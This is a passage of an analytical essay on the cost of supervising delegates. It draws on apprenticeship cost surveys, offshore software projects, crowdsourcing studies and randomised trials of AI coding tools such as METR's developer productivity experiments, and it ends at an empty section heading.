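Apprentices in Germany and Switzerland divide their time between a vocational school and a firm that pays them. In 1974, a German expert commission developed an approach to calculating what apprentices cost the firm, and researchers in both countries still use it. The researchers ask firms how much they pay the apprentice, how much time their trainers spend and what else the training requires, then subtract the value of the apprentice's work from the total cost.

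That value is the hard part. Dionisius, Muehlemann and colleagues (2008), in *Cost and Benefit of Apprenticeship Training*, calculate it as

[αw_u + (1 − α)γw_s]h

Here h is the apprentice's hours of productive work in a year, and α is the share of those hours spent on simple tasks, which are valued at an unskilled worker's wage, w_u. The remaining hours are spent on skilled tasks and are valued at a skilled worker's wage, w_s, multiplied by γ, the apprentice's productivity as a fraction of a skilled worker's. Time spent practising is valued at zero.

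For example, an apprentice might work 1,000 productive hours, 400 of them on simple tasks worth €15 an hour. If she spends the other 600 on skilled tasks and is 60% as productive as a skilled worker paid €25 an hour, those hours are also worth €15 each. Her work is then worth €15,000 in total.

The latest German figures come from a 2022/23 survey of more than 3,000 training firms. Wenzelmann, Schönfeld and colleagues (2025) analysed it for BIBB, Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, in *Eigene Ausbildung oder externe Fachkräftegewinnung* ("Training your own or recruiting skilled workers from outside"). BIBB breaks down the average for one apprentice over one year as follows.

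| Costs | € | Returns | € |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice's pay | 15,808 | Skilled tasks | 10,651 |
| Trainers' time | 6,471 | Simple tasks | 7,045 |
| Equipment and materials | 1,148 | Work in the training workshop | 174 |
| Other | 2,783 | Subsidies | 254 |
| Total | 26,210 | Total | 18,124 |

The average firm therefore loses €8,086 a year on each apprentice. The loss comes from the apprentice's own pay, since the trainers' time costs only €6,471 and the apprentice's skilled and simple tasks are worth €17,696. If supervisors' time were the only cost, delegating to apprentices would be well worth it. By contrast, when a coding agent costs a few dollars and takes up an hour of an engineer's day, the engineer's time is the larger cost.

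BIBB values trainers' time at their hourly wage plus costs such as social insurance. Schönfeld, Wenzelmann and Pfeifer, in *Struktur und Aufwand des betrieblichen Ausbildungspersonals* ("Structure and costs of company training staff"), note that almost all trainers teach during or instead of their usual work, so the firm loses some of their output. The wage only approximates that loss, so if an expert's hour is worth much more to the firm than her pay, the survey understates the cost of her teaching.

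Net costs also vary a lot around the average. According to BIBB, firms made a net gain on about 26% of apprentices. Figures on the website hubbs.schule, taken from BIBB data on three-year courses, put the net cost at €11,818 in the first year, €7,575 in the second and €3,534 in the third. Gross costs hardly change over that time, and the net cost falls because the value of the apprentices' work rises from €15,433 to €24,089.

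In 2000, Swiss firms gained on average from apprentices during training, while German firms lost money. Dionisius and colleagues compared surveys of 1,471 Swiss and 1,825 German firms for that year. The Swiss firms spent more per apprentice, €18,131 a year compared with €15,537, but their apprentices' work was worth €19,044, compared with €8,008 in Germany. The Swiss firms therefore gained €913 a year per apprentice, and the German firms lost €7,528.

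The main reason is that Swiss apprentices spent 83% of their time at the workplace on productive tasks, compared with 57% for German apprentices. Swiss apprentices also spent fewer days at school and on courses. Wages mattered too, because skilled Swiss workers earned over 50% more than skilled German workers, while Swiss apprentices earned less than German apprentices for the first two years. An apprentice who takes over a skilled worker's task therefore saves a Swiss firm more money than a German one.

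Dionisius and colleagues recalculated the German firms' accounts using figures from similar Swiss firms. Swiss wages alone reduced the net cost by only €1,126, because they made the apprentices' work more valuable but also made the trainers' time more expensive. The Swiss division of tasks reduced it by €2,934. Using Swiss wages, tasks and school rules together left a net cost of €934. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because an extra productive hour is worth more where wages are high.

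The German apprentices practised more than the Swiss, but this does not seem to have made them better workers. By the final year, German firms rated their apprentices 68% as productive as skilled workers, and Swiss firms rated theirs 75% as productive. Some of the extra practice may have had benefits that these ratings miss. Still, the two groups were similarly able but produced very different results, mostly because the Swiss apprentices got more real work to do.

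### Six offshore software projects

An offshore software company employs trained programmers, so its weakness as a delegate is usually that it doesn't know enough about the client. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied six projects that a large German financial company gave to Indian vendors. They found four kinds of cost to the client beyond its payments to the vendors.

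Specification and design costs arise when the client works out in detail what the software must do, or even how to build it. Knowledge transfer costs come from teaching the vendor about the client's business and existing systems. Coordination costs come from dividing up the work and linking the two teams, and control costs come from watching the vendor's work and testing what it delivers. Specification and knowledge transfer are mostly briefing, and control is monitoring and checking, though a client that takes over the design is already doing part of the delegate's job.

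The company kept no record of the hours its staff spent on any of this. Dibbern and colleagues instead rated each project's extra costs from interviews with 27 people.

| Project | Work given to the vendor | Company-specific knowledge needed | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTEND | Rebuilding part of the current-account system | High | High |
| CORPORATEPAY | Building a billing system for corporate customers | High | High |
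| INTERCHANGE | Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| SUBSIDPAY | Maintaining a heavily customised payment package | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| CORPACCESS | Maintaining two systems for corporate payments | Medium | Low |
| WEBPORT | Building a web portal with market information | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Extra costs were higher where the vendor needed more knowledge that only the client had. Six projects are too few to establish this firmly, especially as the researchers deliberately picked some that managers considered successes and some that they didn't. The researchers also rated both the extra costs and the knowledge needed themselves. The interviews are more persuasive because they show how the costs arose.

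FRONTEND involved a system that had grown over almost 30 years. It contained business rules that even the department using it no longer knew about, and the documentation had gaps. The vendor was supposed to do 60% of the work, but according to a manager it did 30% and the client did the rest. On CORPORATEPAY, the project manager needed three more people to coordinate with the vendor's staff on site and put the cost at €600,000.

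A client can deal with missing knowledge by teaching the vendor how the business works, or by writing instructions so detailed that the vendor doesn't need to understand the business. Both are hard when much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. INTERCHANGE's project manager guessed that 60% of the knowledge was on paper. On the two projects that needed the most company-specific knowledge, the client's staff had to fly to India to help build and test the software. WEBPORT needed little such knowledge, since a programmer can display share prices without understanding how anyone calculates them.

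A delegate's earlier experience with the client can reduce these costs. Two members of the vendor's team on CORPACCESS, including its leader, already knew the company's systems from another project. CORPACCESS had the lowest extra costs and was the only one of the six projects without quality problems. The FRONTEND vendor had also worked for the company before, but on very different systems, and that experience did not help enough.

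Dibbern and colleagues found that the vendors' software fell short because the programmers did not understand what it was for, and the client spent more time than planned finding errors. Better contracts or penalties would not have fixed this lack of understanding. There was little sign of opportunism (contractors cutting corners when nobody watches them), which economists have often used to explain the cost of supervising contractors. The client's staff described the vendors as motivated and willing to learn.

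Staffing was the exception. Many of the programmers came straight from university, and on four of the projects turnover was a serious problem. When someone left, the client had to explain everything again to the replacement. Dibbern and colleagues count the vendors' failure to disclose these problems as a kind of opportunism, because the vendors knew about them and should have told the client before it signed. But turnover can't be the main cause of the extra costs, because FRONTEND had little of it and its costs were among the highest.

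The client also struggled to find out what the vendors had understood. Managers said the vendors' staff rarely admitted confusion, and one team worked on a document for a long time before anyone noticed it was going in the wrong direction. The managers began asking for partial results earlier and having people explain back what they had heard. They blamed Indian working culture, while a vendor's representative said culture was never a problem. The researchers, who were German or had studied in Germany, acknowledge that their background may have biased their analysis. Whatever the cause, a delegate that doesn't report its confusion forces the supervisor to check more, as the overconfident coding agents did.

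### Underestimating the cost in advance

The company in Dibbern and colleagues' study calculated each project's savings in advance but didn't check whether it achieved them. "Nobody is doing the tracking," said the INTERCHANGE project manager. Larger surveys suggest that many firms expect too much from offshoring, though most do not fall far short of their expectations.

Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring*, analysed 531 projects at 183 American and European firms. In 48% of them, the firm saved less than it had expected, and in about 21% the shortfall was more than 10% of total costs. The average shortfall was 6.7%. Outsourced projects saved about as much as those that firms ran through their own foreign offices, and fell further short only because the firms had expected more from them.

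Larsen and colleagues removed the few projects that saved more than expected, so their figures can't show whether firms tend to be too optimistic. A later survey by the same lead author, *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring* (Møller Larsen, 2016), included such projects. It covered only the most recent projects of Danish and Swedish firms, so that firms couldn't pick out their successes or failures. Of 224 projects, 27.6% cost more than expected, 12.1% cost less and 60.3% cost about what the firm had predicted. Firms that misjudged the cost were more than twice as likely to have underestimated it as overestimated it. The true share of overruns may be higher, because a firm that never counted its managers' hours could easily believe it had met its budget.

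In the first survey, firms' estimates for outsourced work were further off for the kinds of task that vendors rated as more complex. There was weaker evidence that experience with offshoring reduced this effect. Møller Larsen found that projects with underestimated costs also performed worse, although less so when the firm had clearly specified how the offshored work would fit with the rest. Part of that link comes from how the two were measured, since the performance score includes costs and the same person usually rated both.

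### Learning and the choice of cases

These accounts measure the time and money spent on supervision but leave out much of its purpose. Hospitals accept longer operations because they need to train new surgeons, just as senior alignment researchers may mentor juniors even though it takes time from their own work. Around 2000, more than half of German apprentices still worked for the firm that trained them a year after finishing, compared with 36% in Switzerland. BIBB also reports that the cost of recruiting skilled workers from outside has risen much faster than the cost of training them, so a net training cost of €8,086 a year may still be a good investment. A supervisor who delegates to a system that retains nothing between tasks gets no such return on the extra time she spends.

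The cost figures also come from tasks that someone thought worth delegating. The firms in the apprenticeship data chose to train, presumably because it was cheaper or more useful for them than for others, and they chose which jobs to give their apprentices. Delegating more of the remaining work would probably cost more per task than these averages suggest. As a hint of how much more, trainees in the endometriosis data took 15.4% longer than attending surgeons when operating on patients with stage II disease, compared with 10.5% longer overall, although the stage II estimate rests on only 58 operations by trainees.

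## Experiments with crowd workers

Surgeons and people who train apprentices know their delegates and can watch them improve. In crowdsourcing, a requester splits a job into small tasks and offers them online to many strangers, usually for a few cents per task. She supervises these delegates without knowing how skilled they are or how hard they will try.

The best-known marketplace for crowd work is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers have anonymous accounts and choose their own tasks. A requester can restrict a task to workers who pass a short test, and she can refuse to pay for bad work. But first she has to know that the work is bad, and when a task takes only a few seconds, checking an answer can take as long as producing one. By the break-even rule, delegating then can't save her any time, however good the workers are. So requesters often pay several workers to do the same task and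 compare their answers.

### Voting instead of checking

Suppose each worker is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three workers are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each worker is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for any odd number of workers, which produces these figures:

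| Each worker is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps most when workers are moderately good. If they are right less than half the time, it makes the result worse.

The requester can also use the amount of agreement to decide which answers to trust. Three workers who are each right 70% of the time will agree unanimously on 37% of questions, and those answers are right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single worker. The requester could accept the unanimous answers and spend her own time on the rest. This gives her some of the benefit of a well-calibrated delegate, even if no single worker knows when they are wrong.

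All of this depends on workers making mistakes independently. Suppose every worker has the same misconception about 20% of the questions and is right 87.5% of the time on the others. Each worker is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 77% of the time and a majority of five 79%, and adding more workers can't raise that above 80%. Agreement also becomes much less informative. Unanimous answers from three workers are right only 73% of the time, because the workers all give the same wrong answer wherever they share the misconception.

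### How many workers match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested voting on five language tasks that experts had already done, paying for ten answers to each question. In the most detailed comparison, workers read 100 news headlines and rated each for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative it was overall.

A single worker was clearly worse than an expert. One expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while one worker's had a correlation of 0.43. Averaging the ratings of four workers was enough to match one expert on average, but the number needed varied a lot by emotion. Two workers matched an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

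On the other tasks, ten workers together usually did about as well as experts. They judged whether one sentence follows from another with 89.7% accuracy, while experts in earlier studies had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. They put pairs of events in the right order 94% of the time. When asked whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country, they disagreed with the experts' answer in only one of 177 passages. The experts had mislabeled that passage, which was about the Egyptian president, and nine of the ten workers got it right.

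The workers produced 21,690 answers for $25.82, not counting the time Snow and colleagues spent choosing the tasks and writing instructions. A requester only has to write instructions once, so if she spent three hours on them for the 7,000 headline ratings, that would add about a second and a half per rating. Spending three hours on instructions for a single paragraph would not be worthwhile.

Snow and colleagues also improved the results by giving better workers more weight. In the simplest version, the vote of a worker with accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)), so a worker who is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. A more detailed method, which also allowed for workers who lean towards one answer, raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task.

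To estimate the weights, the requester needs questions with known answers. Snow and colleagues suggest that a few would be enough, but their test used the experts' answers to 95% of the questions to estimate the weights for the remaining 5%. A requester with that many expert answers would hardly need the crowd, so the gains may be smaller with a realistic number of test questions.

### When another answer is worth buying

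Simple voting can also be less accurate than the best worker alone. Sheng and colleagues give a formula for three workers of different ability. If the workers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the best one. If they are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, their majority is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. Weighted voting avoids the problem in the first group because the best worker's vote outweighs the other two combined. But the requester has to know who the best worker is, which again requires some checking.

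Most of Sheng and colleagues' paper is about a different choice: whether someone collecting labelled examples to train a computer model should buy another label for an old example or a new example with one label. They tested this on 12 datasets by corrupting correct labels, then training models on the result.

Even when new examples cost nothing beyond their labels, relabelling old ones was sometimes better. On a mushroom dataset, relabelling was better with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, new examples were better, because the model still had a lot to learn from them and the labels were already fairly good.

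Relabelling looks much better when preparing an example is expensive. If preparation costs three times as much as a label, an example costs 4 units with one label and 8 with five, so a requester who buys five labels per example gets half as many examples for the same money. When each label is right 60% of the time, voting among the five raises accuracy to 68%. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of examples on 11 of the 12 datasets, and the two approaches tied on the other.

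Choosing which examples to relabel worked better still when the choice was based on how likely the majority was to be wrong, taking the number of labels into account. By this estimate, a two-to-one majority has about a 31% chance of being wrong and a unanimous three about 6%, while a majority of 600 to 400 is almost certainly right despite the disagreement. Relabelling the examples with the most disagreement did worse in the long run than relabelling everything equally, because it kept buying labels for a small set of examples with mixed labels and never returned to those where the first three labels happened to agree on the wrong answer.

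When Sheng and colleagues combined this estimate with the trained model's uncertainty about each example, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for relabelling everything equally. These results probably overstate the benefit of repeated labelling, because the simulated mistakes were independent and every example was equally hard. Sheng and colleagues say they expect real workers to make correlated errors.

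### Checking work that has no single right answer

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that sent text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening, proofreading or other edits. Two people asked to shorten the same paragraph will almost never produce the same text, so a requester can't simply choose the most common answer. Bernstein and colleagues still found a way to use voting.

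Bernstein and colleagues concluded from dozens of experiments that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One was asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors and corrected a single spelling mistake by inserting one character. Others did too much. One was asked to reword a phrase and replaced an adjective with a list of ten. Even conscientious workers added mistakes. One who was proofreading an essay about *Of Mice and Men* changed the text to say that it was a film.

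Soylent dealt with this through a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, it worked as follows:

1. Find: about ten workers each mark passages that could be shorter. A passage goes forward if at least 20% of the workers marked it.
2. Fix: about five workers see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked passage. Each suggests a shorter version and says whether the passage could go altogether.
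3. Verify: about five new workers see the suggestions and flag any with bad grammar or a changed meaning. A majority vote removes the bad ones.

The first two stages are separate because a lazy worker who chose what to fix would always choose the easiest problem. Separating them also means several people work on the same passage, so the software can offer the writer alternatives. Nobody who suggested a fix for a passage could vote on the fixes for that passage.

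The procedure cut five test documents to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Finding the passages that needed work cost $0.55, rewriting them cost $0.48, and verifying the rewrites cost $0.38, so nearly two-thirds of the money went to finding and verification.

Verification helped only modestly. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters caught 19 of those but also rejected 15 good suggestions. That left 92 suggestions, 18 of them ungrammatical, so the share of ungrammatical suggestions fell from 29% to about 20%. The voters made 33 wrong decisions, while accepting every suggestion would have produced 37. Part of the problem may be that every voter had to flag at least one suggestion, even if all of them were fine. Word's grammar checker caught some errors the voters missed, but both missed 13 of the 37.

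Proofreading went better. Workers found 33 of 49 errors in five texts, compared with 15 for Word's checker, and the procedure corrected 29 of those 33. It worked even though 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical, because the voters only had to pick the best suggestion for each passage, which is easier than judging every one. At that error rate, four suggestions will all be bad only about 4% of the time if the mistakes are independent.

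Bernstein and colleagues also let ten students and office staff write their own instructions for workers, and one of the researchers wrote another five sets. Workers understood the request and made an honest effort 88% of the time, but only about 71% of results had no mistakes. Requests with two requirements often went wrong. For example, when asked to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse, some workers only found a picture. Requesters who mentioned the licence in the task's title got better results. The remaining mistakes were often small, such as one verb left in the wrong tense, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that a user might not notice them.

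Soylent spared the writer most of the checking but added waiting time. The typical worker spent just under two minutes working across the three stages, but the typical wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. Each stage also required waiting for several people. Paragraphs in the test documents took between 44 minutes and about eight hours, and the most technical document took longest.

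Whether Soylent saved money depends on what the writer's time is worth and how quickly she edits. At $75 an hour, $1.41 is worth 68 seconds of her time, and she still has to read the suggestions. If she could shorten the paragraph herself in a minute, she would lose money by delegating it. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether the gain in productivity justifies the expense.

### What novice requesters struggled with

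Unlike Soylent's designers, who had a year of experience with crowd workers, the 19 students studied in *Crowdsourcing from Scratch* (Papoutsaki, Guo and colleagues, 2015) had none. Each student had $30 and 16 days to collect facts about computer science professors at five to ten American universities. They needed ten facts about each professor, including rank, research area and where the professor had studied.

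The students first had to decide how to divide the work. Some gave one worker an entire university, some gave each worker one professor, and some split the job into tasks of a single fact each. Small tasks limit the damage one bad worker can do, but the requester can't give feedback to hundreds of people. Larger tasks make training a worker worthwhile, although one careless person can then ruin a whole university's data.

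Asking for one professor at a time produced significantly more accurate data than asking for a group of professors or for one kind of fact about everyone. The students chose their own methods, though, so some of the difference could come from which students chose each method. Most of the professors had never held a postdoctoral position, but one student who asked for single facts found that workers were reluctant to leave that answer blank and filled in something unrelated, sometimes copied from the instructions.

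Only about half of the students set up separate tasks to check the data. Most of the others had planned to but ran out of money. Those who tried paying reviewers often had to offer more for reviewing than for collecting the data, because a reviewer had to go back to the professor's web page and look everything up again. Asking several workers for the same information worked somewhat better, but it was less effective than usual because workers who didn't know much about computer science tended to make the same mistakes.

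Some students checked results more cheaply by first paying a worker to count a department's professors, then comparing later lists with that number. When earlier answers limited later ones in this way, the data was 77% accurate on average, compared with 66% when workers had no access to each other's results. Pay had almost no relationship with accuracy. Students who thanked workers for good work or pointed out mistakes got significantly better data, but giving feedback takes the requester's time, which crowdsourcing is supposed to save.

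Papoutsaki and colleagues found that requesters tend to underestimate how hard their tasks are, because they already know the subject and the process. The researchers recommend trying a few test tasks before spending the whole budget. They also mention Turkomatic, a tool by Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) that uses crowd workers to help plan how to divide a job. With this tool, the requester delegates part of the briefing too, but would still be wise to check the plan, since a bad division affects everyone who works on the pieces.

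### Why software is harder to crowdsource

Crowd workers were easiest to supervise when Snow and colleagues asked them to label text. Each task took seconds, workers needed only the text on the screen, and the answers were numbers or choices that a computer could compare. Answers in the professor task could also be compared, but the workers needed background knowledge and the checkers had to repeat the research. Soylent's tasks were short, but missing context still caused errors. Its proofreaders didn't know that "GUI" stands for graphical user interface, so they couldn't tell that one writer had meant "GUIs".

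Soylent also had trouble when one part of a text depended on another. In one technical document, two matching phrases each gave a term followed by a second description in brackets. Different workers shortened them, and one cut the words in brackets while the other cut the main phrase. Either edit would have been fine if both workers had made it.

Dependencies like this are common in software. Stol, Caglayan and Fitzgerald, in *Competition-Based Crowdsourcing Software Development*, contrast complex software work with Mechanical Turk tasks, which are much shorter, usually very simple and independent of each other. Stol and Fitzgerald's earlier case study of a multinational company, *Two's company, three's a crowd* (2014), identified several challenges in crowdsourcing software development. A company that gives pieces of a program to strangers has to specify how the pieces fit together, much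 as the German bank's staff had to do for their Indian vendors.

Redundancy can even add to the supervisor's work. Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples pays five strangers to fix the same fault in her login service. They send five different fixes, so she can't choose one by majority vote. Reviewing each one takes her 20 minutes, so she spends up to 100 minutes choosing a fix she could have written in 60. She could pay other programmers to review them, as Soylent did, but they would first have to learn how the login service works.

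Coding agents can produce the five fixes quickly and cheaply, but she still has to choose between them. She could run all five on the same inputs and have a computer count how many produce each output. But if all five agents misunderstood the request in the same way, their fixes would agree on the wrong behaviour. This seems especially likely when the agents are copies of one model. Similarly, if several crowd workers paste a question into the same language model, the requester pays for several answers but gets little more information than one would give her.

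## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

The engineer in the earlier examples can record how long a login fix takes with a coding agent, but she can only guess how long it would have taken without one. Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing which of many tasks people do with AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so any difference in average time is probably due to the AI.

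### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers working on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

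The developers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own time on each task, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. A task that takes 60 minutes without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with it, rather than the roughly 46 minutes the developers expected.

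The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. Screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the self-reported times. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. But the trial had only 16 developers and the confidence interval comes close to zero, so it is stronger evidence against a large time saving than for a slowdown of any particular size.

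### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings, covering 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more often.

The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 71 minutes with AI, that is roughly 9 minutes, but AI made the task 11 minutes longer. Prompting, idle time or slower progress on the rest of the task must account for the other 2 minutes or so, and must also have offset any time the AI saved on writing code.

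Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or undid the changes and gave up. Becker and colleagues describe one developer who wasted at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then did it himself. All the developers said they had to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

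The developers seem to have checked the AI's work carefully. Three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote, and the finished pull requests looked about as good with AI as without it. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why familiar code made AI less useful

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test any of them firmly.

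The developers' knowledge of their own code is probably the most important factor. They had each made about 1,500 changes to their projects. AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had done often and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. On unfamiliar tasks, AI sometimes helped a lot. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

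The break-even rule from earlier shows why familiarity with the code matters so much. On the engineer's 60-minute login fix, the agent has to succeed half the time to break even. A colleague who has never seen the code might need 180 minutes for the same fix, so even if checking takes him 40 minutes instead of 20, the agent only has to succeed 28% of the time.

Expertise also makes briefing harder, because much of what an expert knows isn't written down. One developer in the trial knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The AI lacked this context, and he found such things very hard to explain to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged over 1.1 million lines of code, so there was a lot of this unwritten knowledge. The German bank's Indian vendors had much the same problem.

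Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. But another developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told the researchers that he had actually used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including him brings the group's average speedup to roughly zero.

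Developers might also have been slower with AI because it led them to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task when they could use AI, although this could be chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said their tasks had grown with AI were slowed down less than those who said their tasks hadn't, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

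### Why developers thought they were faster

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted average reductions of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers' mistake probably caused some of the slowdown, since they could stop using AI whenever they wanted and presumably would have done so more often if they had known it made them slower.

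The developers overestimated AI's benefit on every kind of task, but they seem to have known where it would help most. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, it didn't slow them down, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. If they had used it only on the most promising tasks, they might have avoided the slowdown.

The developers may have made this mistake because working with AI feels easier. Some said it did, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested this on 20 computer science students who read short pieces of Java code with and without a chatbot. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student had to press a button. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier. Reaction times were 11.2% longer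 with AI, but the students didn't rate the work as more demanding. They understood the code about equally well either way, though most scores were too close to the maximum to show much.

Overly positive impressions also seem to affect the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, though a typical study used only about five. Studies that asked developers for their impressions mostly reported benefits, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced more neutral and negative results.

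### Earlier trials that found gains

Trials of older and weaker AI tools had found clear gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. The developers had no existing code to understand and could see the tests their server had to pass, so checking was quick. Becker and colleagues add that the AI had probably seen many similar servers in its training data.

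*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines experiments on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. According to InfoQ (2024), the experiments took place in 2022 and 2023 and used a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5. Copilot suggested code as developers typed, so they spent almost no time briefing it and could often accept or ignore a suggestion at a glance.

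Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. MIT Sloan reports that recent hires were among those who benefited most, which fits METR's finding that AI was least useful to people who knew their code well. But Cui and colleagues measured output by counting completed tasks, which is a weaker measure than METR's because developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR fixed the tasks before randomising them, so its developers couldn't do this.

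### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the original trial took part, along with 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. Together they submitted over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published these estimates in February 2026:

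| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI was saving time by then, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger and calls the results unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks ended up in the trial.

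Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would cut one to 50 minutes and the other to 96, saving 27% overall. If she submits only the second task, the trial will show a saving of 4%.

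Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. Others had trouble recording their time while agents ran in the background. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the public data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved about 6% of the time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So developers were right to expect larger savings on those tasks, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference.

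TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that these benefited about as much as the best cases in it, which raised the estimated time saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, but even these might underestimate the saving if developers held back tasks unlike any they submitted, such as one that AI would cut from 20 hours to 2, a saving of 90%.

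The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. Coding agents have since become far stronger and can complete much longer tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to how long the same developers would take today. Epoch AI examined changes that people contributed to OpenAI's public code for Codex and asked AI models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work.

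METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't hold back the tasks best suited to AI. A Stanford team has already run a much larger trial this way, described in the registration for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company in India to work for a day in August 2026 with no AI, a weaker Claude model or a choice of weaker and stronger ones, although it expected only about 5,000 to attend. Employees without coding skills always got AI.

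The trial also varies the briefing. Participants get a precise specification for half the tasks and, for the rest, the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical person explains what they need. Both contain all the necessary information, so the comparison should show how much of AI's benefit depends on someone having already turned a vague request into clear instructions. The registration doesn't include results yet. The results will probably understate AI's benefit for ordinary work, because the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt.

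### Understanding, maintenance and new work

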